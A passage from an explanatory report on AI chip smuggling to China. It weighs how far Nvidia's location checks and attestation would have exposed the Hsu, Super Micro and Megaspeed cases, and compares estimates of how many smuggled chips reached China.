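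The evidence is better for a Blackwell chip, but locating it against the owner's wishes requires a timed reply as well as attestation. According to The Standard, an Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the software would use communication delays, but Nvidia has published no test of the software's accuracy. Until it does, a government official could treat a recent Blackwell attestation as good evidence that the chip is connected and running, but would need separate evidence of which country it is in.

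Nvidia could reduce the problem without waiting for Congress by adding attestation for Hopper, publishing its error rates and setting a deadline for machines that stop reporting. Until then, its inspectors would probably learn most by visiting customers with large numbers of Hopper chips, because the software provides the least evidence about those chips.

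## How much smuggling would location checks catch?

A location check could help expose smuggling when a buyer abroad claims to hold chips that have really gone to China. It would not catch Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia or Singapore, and a rule on new exports would miss many of the chips already sold. The effect of checks would also depend on how much smuggling there is, and estimates vary widely.

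### Counting smuggled chips

CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or perhaps the low thousands. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models, with a range of 1% to 40%.

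Researchers had no count of smuggled chips, so they multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold in a year, using ranges based on news investigations. A later estimate used the same method, with ranges of about 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. Multiplying the low ends gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Most of the uncertainty is about how many chips each dealer sells.

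As a rough check, the researchers also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who disclosed their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If the other sellers had similar stocks, the total was around 100,000 chips. Some listings were probably fake, and the biggest deals were unlikely to appear on a public website. But smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that Chinese buyers did not have much trouble getting them.

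The newest estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April. The research group estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power. A faster chip counts as more than one H100, so the number of actual chips is lower, at about 466,000. Epoch AI also compared its results, in numbers of chips, with the CNAS estimate and one by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology:

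| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 (90% range) | Chips smuggled in 2025 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

The medians are fairly close, but the three estimates are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based half of its model on the CNAS ranges for dealers and sales.

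The other half of Epoch AI's model is a separate check based on publicly alleged cases of diversion. The group reduced the total from these cases to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 700,000 from the dealer method. The weak point is the detection rate, for which Epoch AI used a median of about 25%, guided by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud that may not closely resemble chip smuggling. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected, the total would be a million at a 10% detection rate but only 125,000 at 80%.

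### Nvidia's change of position

For years, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was certain that nobody was smuggling or diverting the company's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) reports that he had previously said there was no evidence of it. As late as October 2026, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that investigators had found only "insignificant diversion".

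On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In his written statement, Huang said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

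Huang's concession was about smuggling in general, and he was more guarded about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation in the United States. On 1 December he told two House committees in writing that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later, in his statement to the Senate, he wrote only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026) pointed out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that the second version could remain true even if investigators prove diversion. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public, he replied that his earlier denial "was not a lie".

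Nvidia's earlier denials are weak evidence that smuggling was rare. A company with few ways of detecting smuggling can truthfully say it has no evidence of it, and Grunewald and Fist argued in 2025 that export law also gives companies little reason to look. Huang's concession is better evidence that smuggling happens, because it was against Nvidia's interest, but he did not say how many chips were involved.

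### Chips bought inside the United States

In December 2025, US prosecutors announced charges in a scheme involving completed and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Citing the plea deal, Epoch AI reports that 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China.

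Hsu inspected one batch in North Carolina on 12 November 2024, according to Covering Katy, a local news site in Texas. He sent paperwork describing the chips as "Computer Servers". They left for Singapore on 25 November, then went to Hong Kong without the required licence.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT firm. The charges were unproven when the department announced them. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates obtained chips through buyers who falsely claimed to be buying for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. Workers at US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "Sandkyan", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts.

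Location checks would probably have missed most of this smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to add a location check to chips before export, but a smuggler who lies about a shipment's contents won't add one. Representative Huizenga's June 2026 text excludes chips inside the United States, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement applies only to neoclouds abroad.

A location check could have helped only if every chip had left the factory with one and American buyers, too, had been required to respond to it. Even then, the chips would have sat in boxes, unable to answer a ping, so the first sign of trouble would have been their failure to appear online weeks or months after the sale. The scheme lasted about seven months, so a strict deadline for responding might have exposed the early purchases before the later ones were made. But it would have put a new obligation on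 every American customer.

The authorities intercepted some of the chips by ordinary means. Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 in Atlanta in February 2025, and the wider operation seized more than $50 million worth. Attestation might still have helped investigators trace the seized chips. Relabeling a chip doesn't change the secret key inside it, so they could have used the key to identify the chip and its first buyer, if Nvidia had kept the necessary records.

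### The missing Super Micro servers

A location check would have had a much better chance of exposing the scheme described in the March 2026 indictment. Prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle servers containing H200 and B200 chips to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, the company's general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, whom they called a "fixer". Fortune (2026) reported at the time that Liaw and Sun were under arrest and Chang was a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

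Prosecutors allege that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought the servers as a front for Chinese customers. The servers went through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where people working with the defendants repackaged them and sent them on to China. The often-quoted $2.5 billion is what the front company bought in 2024 and 2025. The indictment specifies the amount diverted only for late April to mid-May 2025, when about $510 million worth of servers went to China, according to Converge Digest. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers the company ordered ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumed a total of between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. These figures depend on allegations that prosecutors had not yet proved in court.

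Prosecutors say the group hid this by setting out thousands of replica servers for Super Micro's compliance staff to inspect. Cameras filmed people using hair dryers to loosen the labels on real servers and then moving the labels to the replicas, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters.

If the rules had required each chip to respond from Southeast Asia soon after delivery, thousands of chips would have missed the deadline. The front company could have claimed the servers were still in storage, and a warehouse full of convincing boxes would have supported that claim for a while. But prosecutors say the company had no capacity to store or use so many servers, so the excuse would have become less believable with each order.

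With a one-month deadline, officials could have had their first warning in 2024, or by mid-June 2025 at the latest for the $510 million worth of servers diverted that spring. Prosecutors say the scheme grew more brazen over time, so an early warning could have prevented many of the later shipments, though it would not have brought back the first servers.

The case also shows why it matters who receives the warning. Under the Chip Security Act, the exporter would report a missing chip to BIS. In this case, one of the people accused of organising the smuggling was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president of the exporter. Such an executive might be able to explain away a warning or make sure nobody acted on it. That would be much harder if BIS or an independent operator received the results directly.

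### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the hardest case to judge because it involves allegations of both smuggling and remote access. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate the company, which he described as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (Cotton 2025). Commerce had already opened an investigation in 2024, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

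Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company together. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after visiting its data centres, where Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine "some of the boxes". He also said Nvidia had found no evidence that anyone had diverted the chips sent to Malaysia, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026).

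The main evidence for smuggling is a discrepancy in counts of Megaspeed's GPUs. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, mostly recent Blackwell chips. Some might have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia had not visited, so Epoch AI assumed that anywhere from none to all of them had gone to China.

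The governments involved have not settled the question. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Later that month, BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names companies that American exporters may not supply without a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about it and has announced an audit of its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

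A location check would have been very useful to investigators here, and perhaps to Megaspeed. If all 136,000 chips had responded from Malaysia or Indonesia, the company could have disproved the smuggling allegation in days. If 50,000 had not responded, investigators would have known which serial numbers to look for. They could have had that list months after the chips arrived, without waiting for journalists to compare import records with inspection reports.

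The other allegation is that customers in China used Megaspeed's chips remotely. Reuters' Cherney summarised a New York Times report that chips sent to Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to be used this way. Such rentals were generally legal at the time, and the chips would have passed a location check. For the roughly 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia did find, the check would only have confirmed locations Nvidia already knew.

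### The gap left by remote access

Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, treated smuggling and remote access as separate problems in his opening statement to the hearing. He cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to build their models (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

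There is no good public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent this way, and Epoch AI left it out of its total. Megaspeed had 86,000 GPUs in its data centres, more than the 50,000 it could not account for, which suggests that the amount could be large. But 86,000 is only an upper limit on what its Chinese customers could have used at those sites, because some of the chips may have been idle or served other customers.

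Finding these users requires customer, payment and company ownership records. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access makes data centres or their suppliers collect much of this information. Better location checks might increase demand for rented chips, because a Chinese company that can no longer get smuggled hardware may look for a data centre in Malaysia instead. Even then, the government could cut off access to a rented chip by acting against the data centre, whereas it has little hope of recovering a chip in Shenzhen.

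### Chips sold before a rule begins

A new export rule would not cover the roughly 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were already in China by the end of 2025, or the much larger stock of older chips elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's total, which implies a total of around 22 million. Most of these chips may never be smuggled, but smugglers can buy them second-hand.

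The delay before a mandate takes effect adds to the problem. Under the House committee's version, the first requirement might not start until December 2027. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate in Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers would take another 280,000 chips to China in the year before that. The number could be much lower, because authorities have broken up several large operations, or higher if demand keeps growing.

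Older chips should matter less over time. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which had only recently come out, so Chinese buyers wanted the newest hardware. A rule on new exports would cover little of the stock at first, but gradually most of the chips that smugglers want. Existing owners could also install the software voluntarily, or BIS could ask for it when they apply to buy more chips.

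### How much of the smuggling is within reach

Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases gives a rough idea of how much a location check might expose. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list. In each case, a single foreign buyer was supposed to be holding tens of thousands of chips, so a large number of missing replies would be easy to notice. A check with a strict deadline could probably have exposed most of the alleged diversion on the list, if that diversion happened.

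The true share is likely to be lower, because large schemes leave more evidence and so are more likely to be listed. Journalists have also found dozens of Chinese dealers who sell a few chips at a time, though some of them may get their stock from large schemes. A few dozen missing chips at a small company look much like equipment waiting for repair.

Smugglers would also change their methods. They could spread their orders over many small front companies, or buy more chips inside the United States, as Hsu's network did. Both would take more time and money than placing one large order in Malaysia. Grunewald and Fist valued location checks partly because the checks would help show which exporters and resellers had handled the missing chips. They wanted BIS to let companies import chips only if they regularly proved that the chips were outside China.

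The checks would also produce more leads than BIS could follow with the staff it had in 2025. Grunewald and Fist found that one export control officer handled investigations, inspections and outreach across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that BIS had spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024. They estimated that chip smugglers could probably spend more than fifteen times as much on smuggling as BIS could on stopping them.
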